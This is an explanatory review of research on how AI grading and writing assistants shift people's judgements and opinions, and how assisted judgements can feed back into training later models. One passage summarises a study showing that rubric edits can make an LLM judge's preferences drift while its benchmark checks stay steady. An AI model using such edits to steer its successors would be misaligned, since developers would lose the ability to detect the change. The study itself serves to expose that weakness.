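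The researchers measured the "grading fairness gap", the difference between the teacher's mark and the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have a gap of 3 points in either case.

| Proposed mark | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI's mark | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

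When the mark was too harsh, the gap was 22% larger if the teachers thought the mark came from an AI rather than a colleague. The gap for a colleague's mark was 1.38 points on a ten-point scale, and the difference was 0.30 points after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county, age, experience and other characteristics. Without adjustment, the difference was 0.20 points, or about 14%.

For lenient marks, the difference between the labels was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval includes an increase as large as the one for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues also analysed all the teachers together and found that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks. This is better evidence that teachers respond differently to harsh and lenient AI marks than the non-significant result for lenient marks alone.

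Both groups of teachers saw the same proposed mark of 5, so the number itself should have influenced them about equally, and comparing the groups largely isolates the effect of the source. Teachers were more willing to leave the harsh mark in place when it came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues call this "source-based deference". The experiment can't show how much the 5 itself influenced the teachers, because it had no group without a proposed mark.

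The study also can't show a lasting change in severity. Each teacher reviewed only one proposed mark, and a teacher who left an AI's harsh mark unchanged may have graded the next exercise as generously as before. The researchers had measured each teacher's leniency using baseline exercises. Having the teachers mark a comparable set at the end, without proposed marks, would have been a first test of whether their severity had changed.

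Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect for harsh marks to perceived ability. In their account, teachers who saw the AI as a competent grader were more willing to accept its mark. But teachers rated human graders as more able than the AI for both harsh and lenient marks, which is hard to reconcile with this account. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their own marks, so some may have been justifying their choice.

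The effect for harsh marks was clear among teachers who were under 51, held a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. It was small and not significant in the opposite groups. The differences between groups are uncertain, but the result for teachers who felt confident with technology fits Beck and colleagues' finding that people who like AI catch fewer of its errors. Familiarity with AI tools may not make people grade more independently.

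### Whether following advice is anchoring

A suggestion can contain useful information, though results like these are often called anchoring bias. Collins (2025) objects to the term in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, which discusses two experiments by Rastogi and colleagues. Online workers predicted whether students would pass a class, with an AI's prediction to help them. The researchers told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate, which was true on the practice examples, but in the main task of the second experiment it was right only about 60% of the time. On the cases it got wrong, workers who saw its predictions did worse than those who worked alone. Rastogi and colleagues attributed this to anchoring bias.

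Collins argues that the workers had good reason to follow the predictions. Suppose a worker thinks a student has a 40% chance of passing, and an AI that she believes to be 85% accurate predicts a pass. If the AI is equally accurate for students who pass and students who fail, and its errors are unrelated to hers, Bayes' rule gives

odds of passing = (0.40/0.60) × (0.85/0.15) ≈ 3.8

or a chance of about 79%. With the true accuracy of 60%, the last fraction would be 0.60/0.40, the odds would be 1, and the chance would be 50%. Her estimate is too high because the researchers misled her, even though she reasoned correctly from what they had told her. And the workers who saw the AI's predictions did better than the others on the cases it got right, as one would expect if they were using it as evidence.

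Collins also points out that Rastogi and colleagues could see only whether a worker's prediction matched the AI's, so they could not tell anchoring from deference.

Collins thinks the more common problem is that people give good advice too little weight. He cites Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 studies, in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and on average the predictions did not improve their performance. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own information, which can be a mistake if the radiologist and the AI rely on the same evidence. For example, if the worker and the AI both expect a student to pass because of her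 earlier grades, multiplying the odds as above counts those grades twice.

Collins's objection is strongest when a judgment can be factually right or wrong. An assistant's low score may alert a teacher to a flaw she missed in an essay's argument, but it is not evidence of how much originality should count, unless she has reason to treat the assistant as an authority on that question.

The objection is weaker for the Greek teachers. They could see that four of the five answers were correct, so they learned little from a proposed mark of 5. A few may still have assumed that the grader had deducted points for something not on the list.

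### Separating the explanations

An experiment could distinguish rational updating, deference and anchoring by varying how informative the suggested scores are and telling graders the truth about them. Graders would first score an essay alone, then see a suggested score, then give a final one. Some suggestions would come from a lottery that the graders watch. Others would come from assistants with known records of accuracy, and a few of those suggestions would contain an error that anyone who read the essay carefully would notice. In their pure forms, the three processes would produce different results.

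| | Score from a lottery | Assistant with a better record | Suggestion with an obvious error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational updating | No effect | Larger shift toward the suggestion | Little or no shift |
| Deference | No effect | More suggestions copied exactly | Grader copies the error |
| Anchoring | Partial shift | Much the same partial shift | Partial shift |

Real graders will probably mix these processes, so researchers would have to compare the size of each effect. Viewers of the random ratings that Bockstedt describes were sensitive to the system's reliability, which suggests that they took the ratings for genuine predictions. If they did, those ratings don't supply the evidence for the lottery column.

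If a grader scores the essay alone before seeing the suggested score, researchers can calculate k, the share of the distance between the two scores that she then moves toward the suggestion. But she may be less willing to change a score she has already committed to than she would be in ordinary use. A second group should therefore see the suggestion from the start, and a third should see none.

*AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) uses part of this design with 372 Danish primary care physicians. The physicians make diagnostic and treatment decisions about written cases of possible urinary tract infection before and after they receive a test result. The result is randomly presented as either an AI prediction or a common dipstick test, with the same accuracy. If physicians who accept the stated accuracy respond more strongly to one label than the other, the difference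 must come from their attitude to the source.

Goulas and colleagues have registered a follow-up, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025), that will measure how teachers' use of AI advice depends on its accuracy. If teachers accept good advice much more often than bad, they are at least checking it, while accepting both equally often would suggest that they are deferring to it. The study will also measure how much marks vary between teachers, which could show whether the advice makes their marks more alike. To identify anchoring, researchers would still need to show teachers a suggested mark that the teachers know is worthless.

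## Whether the change lasts when the assistant is removed

Deference and anchoring should largely end when a grader can no longer see the assistant's verdicts. But if she has shifted her weights to 0.4 for originality and 0.6 for clarity, she will fail essay A and pass essay B even when she grades alone. Removing the assistant is therefore the best single test of whether her standard has changed.

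In the full version of this test, everyone judges some work alone, a randomly chosen half then use the assistant for a while, and everyone finishes by judging alone again. One way to express the result is

share remaining = (difference between the groups in the final round) / (difference between the groups during assistance)

Suppose graders with an assistant pass 70% of a set of essays and graders without it pass 50%. If the first group passes 60% in a final round without the assistant and the second group still passes 50%, half the effect remains. If the first group had only been deferring to the assistant, none of the effect would remain. Any remaining effect means that something has carried over, but it could be a habit that wears off within the hour, so the length of the gap before the final round matters.

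### Learning a biased system's threshold

Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute tested for this kind of carry-over in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*. The participants were psychology students in one experiment and members of an online panel in the other two. They looked at pictures of tissue samples, each containing 2,500 dark and light cells, and decided whether each patient had a fictitious disease. Half the participants learned that a majority of dark cells meant disease, and the other half learned that a majority of light cells did.

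Some participants also saw a label, "positive" or "negative", which they believed came from an AI system. In the first two experiments, the labels were right for 50 of the 60 pictures and wrong for all ten pictures in which 40% of the cells were dark. For participants who took dark cells as the sign of disease, the labels marked samples as diseased at 40% dark and healthy at 30%, as if the threshold lay between those figures instead of at 50%. Vicente and Matute call this a bias, but anyone who learned it would in effect have learned a new threshold.

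The first experiment did not test people without help afterwards. In the second, 100 people classified 60 pictures with the labels and 99 did so without them, and then both groups classified 25 pictures without labels. In the first phase, the assisted group misclassified 35% of the critical pictures and the control group 6%. In the second phase, the figures were 18% and 5%, so the difference between the groups was about 45% of its earlier size. Both groups made very few mistakes on the other pictures, which suggests that the assisted group had not simply become careless.

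The final round also included five pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, a type that participants had not seen before and that the rule did not cover. The assisted group classified 58% of them in the direction of the system's error, compared with 43% in the control group (a standardised difference of d = 0.37, usually considered small to medium). Remembering the labels of particular pictures would not explain this result, but a shifted threshold would, because 50% dark is well above a cut-off somewhere between 30% and 40%.

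In the third experiment, 197 people did the task both with and without the system's labels. Those who began with the labels got 37% of the critical pictures wrong, then 33% when they worked alone. Those who began alone got 7% wrong, then 37% once the labels appeared. Nearly all of the effect therefore remained in the first group after the labels were removed, and practising alone first did not prevent the second group from making errors with the labels. About 81% of participants said they had noticed mistakes in the system's advice.

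Vicente and Matute considered whether people who had relied on the labels just needed time to start looking carefully again. If so, their errors should have declined over the unaided phase, but in the third experiment they did not decline significantly. Vicente and Matute describe an influence "in the long term", but the unaided phase directly followed the assisted one, and their data cover a single session. Later versions of the task took about 13 or 14 minutes in total.

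### Replications with a warning

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three more experiments with the same task. The last had 243 participants and included a group that never saw labels. Of the two groups that saw labels, one first read a warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows error rates on the critical pictures, with the earlier experiment for comparison.

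| | With labels (control group) | Alone afterwards (control group) | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second experiment | 35% (6%) | 18% (5%) | 45% |
| 2026, no warning | 35% (4%) | 24% (6%) | 58% |
| 2026, with warning | 32% (4%) | 15% (6%) | 32% |

The effect carried over again in the group without a warning, which made significantly more errors alone than the control group did (p = 0.001). The warned group did not differ significantly from the control group, and Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning helped. But the warned group did not differ significantly from the unwarned group either, so this experiment is weak evidence that the warning helped. The warned and unwarned groups both classified the evenly split pictures in the system's direction more often than the control group did.

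The other two experiments give mixed support. Among 198 online participants, those who read the warning made fewer errors over the whole task. When working alone, they had an error rate of about 14%, compared with about 28% for the rest. Among 175 students, a notice that 20% of the advice was wrong reduced errors in the later part of the assisted phase, but the groups did not differ significantly once they worked alone. Students who got no notice estimated the system's error rate at 22%, quite close to the true 17%, but still made the most errors on the critical pictures.

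In the two larger experiments, it made no clear difference whether the system's errors were false alarms or missed cases, so there is no sign that people pick up a lenient threshold more readily than a strict one. The carry-over looks reliable for this task, though the same researchers ran all these experiments.

### Faces, dots and financial managers

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments, with 1,401 participants overall, on people who interacted repeatedly with a biased system. In one task, people saw twelve faces for half a second and judged whether they were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but the AI system, a neural network, answered "more sad" about 65% of the time.

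Fifty people first judged 150 sets alone. They then judged another 300, and each time gave an answer, saw the system's answer and decided whether to change their own. Glickman and Sharot focused mainly on the first answers, which people gave before seeing the system's answer for that set. Participants answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time at baseline and 56.3% on average during the interaction (d = 0.84). The rate rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last, which was about three-quarters of the way from the participants' baseline to the system's rate.

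Other participants saw answers from people instead of the AI. Those answers were less biased, at 54.8% "more sad", so a simple comparison couldn't separate the effect of who the partner was from the effect of its answers. Glickman and Sharot therefore added two groups and misled them about whether their partner was a person or an AI. The table shows how many percentage points the rate of "more sad" answers rose above baseline.

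| | Participants told it was an AI | Participants told it was a person |
|---|---|---|
| Answers came from the AI | +6.4 | +3.9 |
| Answers came from people | +2.5 | +0.9 (not significant) |

People learned more from the AI's answers, which were more biased and probably more consistent, and they also learned more when they believed the source was an AI. They changed their answer 33% of the time when it differed from an AI's, compared with 11% when it differed from a person's.

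In a second task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots went from left to right. One algorithm's estimates were about 25 points too high. People who worked only with that algorithm came to overestimate by about 5 points on average, and the error grew from block to block. With an accurate algorithm, people's own estimates became more accurate. The same learning can therefore improve or distort judgement, depending on what the system gets wrong. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally large.

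Participants gave these first answers without seeing advice on the current item. But they were still working with the system and had seen its previous answer only moments earlier, so they may have been predicting what it would say next. The face and dot experiments show learning during use, but they can't show whether the effect would have lasted after the system was removed.

A third experiment, with 100 people, did take the AI away. Participants looked at photographs of six people of different races and sexes and chose the one most likely to be a financial manager. Some then viewed pictures of financial managers from Stable Diffusion, an AI image generator, in which 85% were white men. Others viewed abstract patterns. Both groups then repeated the original task. The share choosing white men rose from 32.4% to 38.2% in the group that saw the AI pictures and went from 28.4% to 27.3% in the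 other group. The difference between these changes is about 7 percentage points (d = 0.46).

Nobody had advised the participants on any of the photographs, so they had no verdict to defer to. But the effect may have been a change in their beliefs about who does the job, like the change in the property professionals' beliefs about prices after they saw explained predictions. Someone could expect most financial managers to be white men and still apply the same standard to every candidate. Glickman and Sharot leave the question of how long the effect lasts to further research.

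### Opinions after writing with an assistant

Writing assistants only suggest how a sentence might continue, so users have no verdict to copy. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote without an assistant. The rest saw suggestions from GPT-3, a language model the researchers had set up to argue either for or against social media. A suggestion appeared about a second and a half after the writer paused, and the writer could accept it word by word.

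After the writing task, all participants took a survey about social media. The researchers delayed the main question so that participants would be less likely to give the answer they thought was wanted. The opinions people expressed in both their writing and the survey had shifted toward the assistant's side. Most participants did not notice that the assistant was biased, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023). Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in the article that co-writing feels like "expressing my own thoughts with some aid".

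The assistant in this experiment was unusually one-sided. When a writer argued strongly for the opposite view, the model tended to continue that argument, so Jakesch and colleagues inserted a hidden instruction before the writer's latest sentence to steer the model back to its assigned side. An ordinary assistant that continues whatever the writer has started might change opinions less, or mainly reinforce the ones the writer already holds.

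*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a preprint by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, reports similar results from two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Many people presumably already had opinions on these questions. Naaman, who also worked on this study, told Scientific American that warnings before or after the task made no difference.

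The warnings may have worked better in some of the tissue experiments because people could check a suspicious label against the picture. A writer who has just produced a fluent paragraph in favour of standardised testing has nothing comparable to check it against. She may also want her survey answers to match what she wrote, in which case the assistant would have influenced her partly through her own words.

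An attitude is a position on a question, while a criterion is a reason for counting a piece of work as good. A teacher could come to believe that social media is good for society and still give the same marks to essays on either side. Her new opinion might affect her marks, because people often find arguments for their own side more convincing. She would then score some essays higher for argument, without necessarily changing how much argument counts. To find out whether a writing assistant had changed her criteria, researchers would have to ask her to grade essays, including some on unrelated topics, before and after she used it.

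The survey experiments show that people can move toward an assistant's position without receiving advice from it and without noticing. A grading assistant that helps a teacher write her comments might shift her criteria in a similar way. If it regularly completes her sentences with praise for clear structure, she will repeatedly give clear structure as a reason for a good mark.

### Professional Go after 2016

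All of these experiments either lasted a single session or provide no data on later months. Go, a board game in which two players compete to surround territory, offers evidence over a much longer period. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Professionals have since studied with programs that estimate the chance of winning after each possible move. They can't consult these programs during tournament games, so they judge moves there unaided.

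Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used a Go program to estimate how each move affected the player's chance of winning, compared with the move the program would have chosen. By this measure, players' decisions improved after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more previously unrecorded moves, which became associated with better decisions.

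Professional Go players used to regard an early invasion of the corner as a poor exchange, because the invader gained a little territory while the opponent gained influence over the rest of the board. After 2016 the early invasion became common. Players may have come to give outside influence less weight in the weighted sum, or they may have kept their weights and learned that the influence was worth less than they had thought.

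The case has three weaknesses as evidence of carry-over. All professionals could learn from the new programs at around the same time, so there is no comparison group. They also keep studying with the programs between games, so none of them has been without the assistant for long. Finally, a program supplied the measure of quality, so a player who only copied the program's preferences would appear to improve.

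Game results provide a check on that last problem. A program's estimate predicts who will win, and programs that choose their moves by such estimates have beaten the strongest human players. A professional who adopts the program's standard therefore has good reason to think it better than her old one. Games between humans would not be enough to show this, because each has one winner and one loser, which keeps the average win rate at 50% however much the players' shared standard changes.

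Essay marking has no equivalent contest to show whether an assistant that weights clarity at 0.8 marks better than a teacher who weights it at 0.4. Someone could check whether high essay marks predict later success at university, but people would still disagree about whether essay marks are meant to predict that.

### Learning to mark with an AI

Some education researchers want students to develop evaluative judgement, the ability to judge the quality of their own and other people's work, partly by internalising expert criteria. If an assistant applied those criteria well, students' drift toward its standards would be a sign that the teaching had worked.

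Wu, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing graduate students' evaluative skills through AI-supported collaborative marking*, compared four ways of marking 121 graduate research papers. Students marked alone, an AI marked alone, an AI marked with the help of retrieved reference material, or students marked together with an AI. The marks covered rigour, originality, significance and academic conventions. Wu and colleagues compared them with experts' marks using the mean absolute error,

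MAE = average of |mark given − expert's mark|

which ignores whether a mark is too high or too low. The error fell from 3.260 to 1.221 when students worked with the AI, and the marks became more consistent.

The proposed explanation is that the AI makes the experts' criteria explicit and points out where a student's judgement departs from them, so the student reconsiders and, over several cycles, learns to apply the criteria herself. The study also found that, when working with the AI, students in later years planned, monitored and reflected in a more structured way, while those in earlier years relied more on trial and error.

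Marks that students gave with the AI's help had less error than marks from students or an AI working alone. This doesn't show that the students' own judgement had improved, because combining two imperfect marks can reduce error even if nobody learns anything. If a student's mark is 3 points too high and the AI's is 2 points too low, their average is only half a point too high, but the student may still be 3 points too generous when she marks alone. Wu and colleagues say only that the changes in how students worked "may contribute" to their skill in assessment.

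A direct test would have students mark papers alone before and after a course of AI-supported marking. A comparison group would spend the same time marking papers without the AI and then seeing experts' marks, because practice with feedback may be enough to change how students mark. The test would also need papers on which the AI and the experts disagree. Students whose marks on those papers moved toward the experts' would have learned something about expert standards, while those whose marks moved toward the AI's would have picked up its peculiarities.

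How students use the AI may matter more than how good its comments are. Wu and colleagues cite research by Alsaiari and colleagues suggesting that requiring students to explain their reasoning or rate their confidence before they see the AI's feedback could help. That would also give researchers a record of each student's judgement before the AI could affect it.

### Months, experts and work without a right answer

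Experiments that take the assistant away usually test people within the same session. Effects that last for minutes might disappear within days, or they might grow with months of use, as the bias in the face task grew over 300 trials. Glickman and Sharot expect how long the change lasts to depend on the length of exposure, how noticeable the bias is and how people regard the AI, but they did not test any of these.

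There is little evidence about experts. Vicente and Matute describe a case study by Kwong and colleagues of clinicians whose decisions changed after they repeatedly saw an AI model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe that the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria and adopted them. Teachers' or reviewers' criteria could drift in a similar way, but a case study of one group can't rule out other reasons for the clinicians' change.

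Most of the tasks also had a right answer. Participants in the tissue experiments could have found the system's mistakes by applying the rule they had just learned, but many adopted the mistakes anyway. A teacher judging originality has no such rule, which might make her easier to influence. But she may care more about originality than the participants cared about the proportion of dark cells, and so hold on to her standard more firmly.

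The tissue task depended on a single feature, so people could shift their threshold but had no other criteria to add or reweigh. The opinion surveys did not measure any of the three parts of a standard: which criteria people used, how much each one counted and what they would accept as good enough. No published study appears to have given experienced graders an assistant for several months, taken it away for several weeks, and then measured each part separately.

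## When assisted judgements train the next assistant

In the experiments that took an assistant away, the assistant had stayed the same while people used it. Commercial assistants change, and developers train new versions partly on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the developer trains the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If the standards of the people comparing answers have moved toward the current assistant's, the next assistant learns those changed standards.

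Other papers raise similar worries about what models learn through RLHF. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in a rater's state during a labelling session distort the labels, and whether that distortion persists through training. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that a content-moderation model could learn its annotators' reactions to particular wording instead of a stable public standard.

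Developers also use human judgements to test models, and in those tests the loop can look like progress. This happened with GPT-4's inflated F1 scores, and perhaps with the ideation system that Zhang and colleagues tuned.

### A two-line model

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described how a group can reach consensus if its members repeatedly replace their opinions with a weighted average of everyone's. A version with two members, a grader and an assistant, can illustrate the loop, though it doesn't describe any real pair. Let h be the weight the grader gives originality and a the weight the assistant gives it. In each round she works with the assistant for a while, and the developer then fits a new version to her judgements:

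new h = h + p(a − h)

new a = a + q(h − a)

Here p is the share of the gap that the grader closes in a round, and q is the share that the assistant closes. The gap shrinks by the factor 1 − p − q each round. The quantity q·h + p·a never changes, because the grader's move adds pq(a − h) to it and the assistant's move subtracts the same amount. If p and q are positive and add up to less than 1, both weights therefore settle at

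(q·h₀ + p·a₀) / (p + q)

where h₀ and a₀ are the starting weights. The table starts from the grader's 0.6 and the assistant's 0.2. In the first case the grader adjusts five times as fast as the assistant, and in the second the speeds are swapped.

| Round | Grader (p = 0.10, q = 0.02) | Assistant (same case) | Grader (p = 0.02, q = 0.10) | Assistant (same case) | Gap in either case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
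| Start | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Eventually | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |

In the first case, the grader falls below 0.5 in the third round and from then on fails essay A and passes essay B. In the second case, she never changes her verdicts, but the assistant changes its own and passes A and fails B from the nineteenth round. The gap between them closes at the same rate in both cases, so a developer who tracked only their agreement could not tell which one had changed.

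The end point depends only on the ratio of p to q. If both were a tenth as large, the grader would reach the same end point, only more slowly. If q were zero, she would eventually adopt the assistant's 0.2. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) studies a related case, in which an AI system alters the opinions people express to one another but does not change as a result.

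The second line assumes that the developer can learn the grader's own standard. If she sees the assistant's scores while grading essays, her labels may not reflect that standard. In the earlier example, the grader moves 35% of the way toward each suggested score, so her scores imply a weight of 0.46 instead of 0.6. An assistant fitted exactly to those scores would move from 0.2 to 0.46, giving q = 0.65. In general, if she moves a share k of the way toward the suggestions, an exact fit gives q = 1 − k. If she copied every score, the assistant would be fitted to its own standard and learn nothing about hers, even if hers had never changed.

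### Whether anyone has measured p and q

No published study appears to have measured both values for evaluative criteria over successive versions of an assistant. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) comes nearest, with an experiment on opinions. Most of its 266 participants debated a controversial topic with GPT-4o, which the researchers had set up to argue against each person's view. A control group read a static opposing statement instead. The table shows the average change in position, in either direction, on a five-point scale.

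| Group | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Static statement | 0.75 | 0 |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Chatbot with personal information about the user | 0.93 | 1.48 |

The people who debated the chatbot changed their positions only slightly more than those who read a statement, while the chatbot changed its position considerably. In the standard group, the person and the chatbot moved closer together without swapping positions in 69 of 84 conversations, and the chatbot moved more than the person in 44 of those 69.

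These figures can't be converted into p and q because they count moves away from the other side as well as toward it, and because they concern opinions. Nobody retrained GPT-4o either. It adjusted its position only within each conversation, and the next user would have started with the original model. If a developer trained a model on such conversations, q might be above zero, but its size would depend on how much weight the developer gave them.

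Bauer and colleagues' experiment with property professionals gives a rough value of p for factual beliefs, about 0.25 after one session of predictions with explanations. It is unknown whether a teacher's view of how much originality should count would shift as far.

### Lock-in

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models the loop with many users. The paper defines lock-in as one set of beliefs becoming dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade. In its model, a group of people and one language model estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps taking noisy measurements, reports her overall belief to the language model, and receives its summary of everyone's beliefs. She treats the summary as independent evidence, although it already includes what she reported earlier. She therefore counts her own belief twice and reports it with more confidence, which the language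 model passes on to everyone else.

Whether the group recovers depends on

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

where N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is the trust the model places in each person's reported belief, and λ₂ is the trust each person places in the model's. If the product is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the true value. If it is more than 1, the group becomes confident in a false one. With 100 people, trust only slightly above 0.1 in each direction is enough. But Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each voice less as a group grows, so a large number of users doesn't guarantee lock-in.

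Graders could count their own opinions twice, even though a grading standard has no true value for them to get wrong. Suppose a teacher finds that the newest assistant agrees with her about clarity. She may take this as outside confirmation, even though the assistant learned that view from her and other teachers whom an earlier version had influenced. It would then be harder to persuade her that her earlier view of originality was right.

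Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, held opinions on topics from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy acted as an authority that read all the opinions and broadcast a summary. On each of four topics, the opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On one topic, the average rose from about 0.5 to about 0.9, whereas averaging the opinions with equal weights would have kept it near 0.5.

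Other simulated agents behave more as DeGroot's model predicts. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), agents based on DeepSeek V3 matched its predictions closely, while those based on Mistral Large matched them less well. The results seem to depend on which language model simulates the people, so they are weak evidence about actual people.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They measured the variety of concepts in the users' own messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. If the loop narrows people's ideas, variety should start to fall faster when the site switches to a model version trained on newer human data. On their main measure, this happened at all three switches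 they could study.

The other results were less consistent. Over the whole period, variety on the main measure fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5-turbo. Among the most active users, variety was lower after version switches on all six measures, but only two of the six results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. There were also only three dates, and something else may have changed around each one. Even if the loop narrowed the topics people raised, they may not have started judging those topics by the model's criteria.

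### Edited rubrics and the models trained on them

A changed standard can also reach the next model without a human grader. Developers often have an LLM judge produce the preference labels using a written rubric, and they check the judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels on a benchmark. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, found that edits to the rubric can shift a judge's preferences on other data while its benchmark results stay steady, which they call rubric-induced preference drift. The table shows their largest effects, measured by how often the same judge agreed with human labels under two rubrics.

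| Criterion | Benchmark, original and edited rubric | Other data, original and edited rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 72.8%, 73.2% | 61.9%, 52.4% |
| Harmlessness | 68.6%, 70.6% | 82.6%, 54.7% |

Ding and colleagues deliberately searched for edits with this effect, so the figures show how far a judge can shift unnoticed. Ordinary editing probably shifts it less. When they refined rubrics only to improve benchmark results, the same judge's agreement on other data changed by between −4.7 and +2.4 percentage points. Reading the rubrics would not have revealed the problem, since human reviewers and two LLMs tended to prefer the edited rubrics to the originals in blind comparisons.

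Models trained on the shifted judge's labels inherited the shift. Another LLM compared their answers with those of models trained on the original judge's labels. On the data where the judge had shifted, this LLM preferred the answers from the shifted judge's models in only 40.2% of comparisons for helpfulness and 41.7% for harmlessness. Those models also lost more often than they won on the benchmark data, where the judge had passed its check. In one example, an edited rubric favoured short answers, and the model trained with it gave a one-word answer where a brief explanation would have been more useful.

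An assistant could cause a similar shift by suggesting the rubric edits. A developer might accept them because they read well and the benchmark results hold, and the next model would move toward the assistant's preferences. Ding and colleagues did not test whether assistants tend to suggest such edits. Having three judges vote reduced the loss of agreement by at most 3.7 points. Requiring the edited rubric to pass a second benchmark helped on some tasks but left the largest loss, 27.9 points, unchanged.

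Standard checks can also miss faults in human labels. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers and explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. People did not report 91% of these swaps, and some wrote reasons for preferring the answer they had rejected.

Wu then trained reward models on data in which some labels were reversed. Reversing 10% of them at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing 30% did far more damage when the affected pairs were close calls than when one answer was clearly better. An assistant probably sways people mainly on close calls, so it could change the labels whose reversal does the most damage. But Wu reversed the labels directly, so the experiment doesn't measure how many labels an assistant would change.

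### Outside evidence, new graders and correction

The two-line model has no source of information beyond the grader and the assistant. *Performative Prediction* (2020) provides a more general framework for retraining a model on data that the model has influenced, and identifies conditions under which retraining settles down. Later results of this kind usually require the influence to be small. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that strong influence need not win if the outcomes also contain something the model doesn't affect. Suppose that people's average rating of an essay is

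rating = α × quality + β × (the current model's score)

and that the developer refits the model to these ratings each round. If β is between 0 and 1, the model's score approaches α/(1 − β) times the essay's quality. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, it ends up equal to the quality, even though the model's own score dominates every rating. If β is 1 or more, the developer has to shrink or rescale the scores to stop them growing.

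The final scores preserve the essays' ranking but not their absolute quality. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.8, every score ends at half the essay's quality, so an unchanged pass mark would fail more essays. Hardt also shows that uneven influence can distort the ranking. If β is 0.8 for an essay of quality 8 but 0.9 for a more polished essay of quality 6, their scores end at 4 and 6. The result also assumes that quality is independent of the model. If quality means whatever graders value, and the assistant has changed what they value, there is no stable measure of quality to recover.

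Fresh data can supply a stable source. Suppose a developer trains each new language model on a mixture of 10% fresh human text and 90% text from the previous model. In Hardt's analysis, the model's distance from the human source halves in about seven rounds. If the developer keeps all the old text and adds each new mixture to it, halving takes about 1,500 rounds, assuming all batches are the same size. For an evaluation assistant, the equivalent of fresh human text would be unaided judgements from graders whose standards had not drifted.

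New graders could provide such judgements. Take the case where p is 0.10 and q is 0.02, and suppose that after every round a tenth of the graders leave and newcomers with the original weight of 0.6 replace them. The graders' average weight then follows

new h = 0.9 × [h + p(a − h)] + 0.1 × 0.6

The graders' weight still drops below 0.5 in the fourth round and reaches a low of 0.44 around the fifteenth. It rises above 0.5 again in the sixty-fourth round, and both the graders and the assistant eventually settle at 0.6. With one new assistant a year, the graders would spend about 60 years on the wrong side of 0.5. If the newcomers had learned to write with an assistant and arrived with a weight of 0.3, everyone would settle at 0.3 instead.

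The same equation, known as the Friedkin–Johnsen model, describes graders who never leave but stay partly attached to their first opinion. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) sets out this model alongside DeGroot's and also considers agents who give more weight to opinions close to their own. If graders favoured assistants with opinions close to their own, they might split into camps, each with an assistant that agreed with it. But several assistants could also have much the same effect as one, since GPT-4's and Llama's labels for community conversations were more similar to each other than to those of unaided people.

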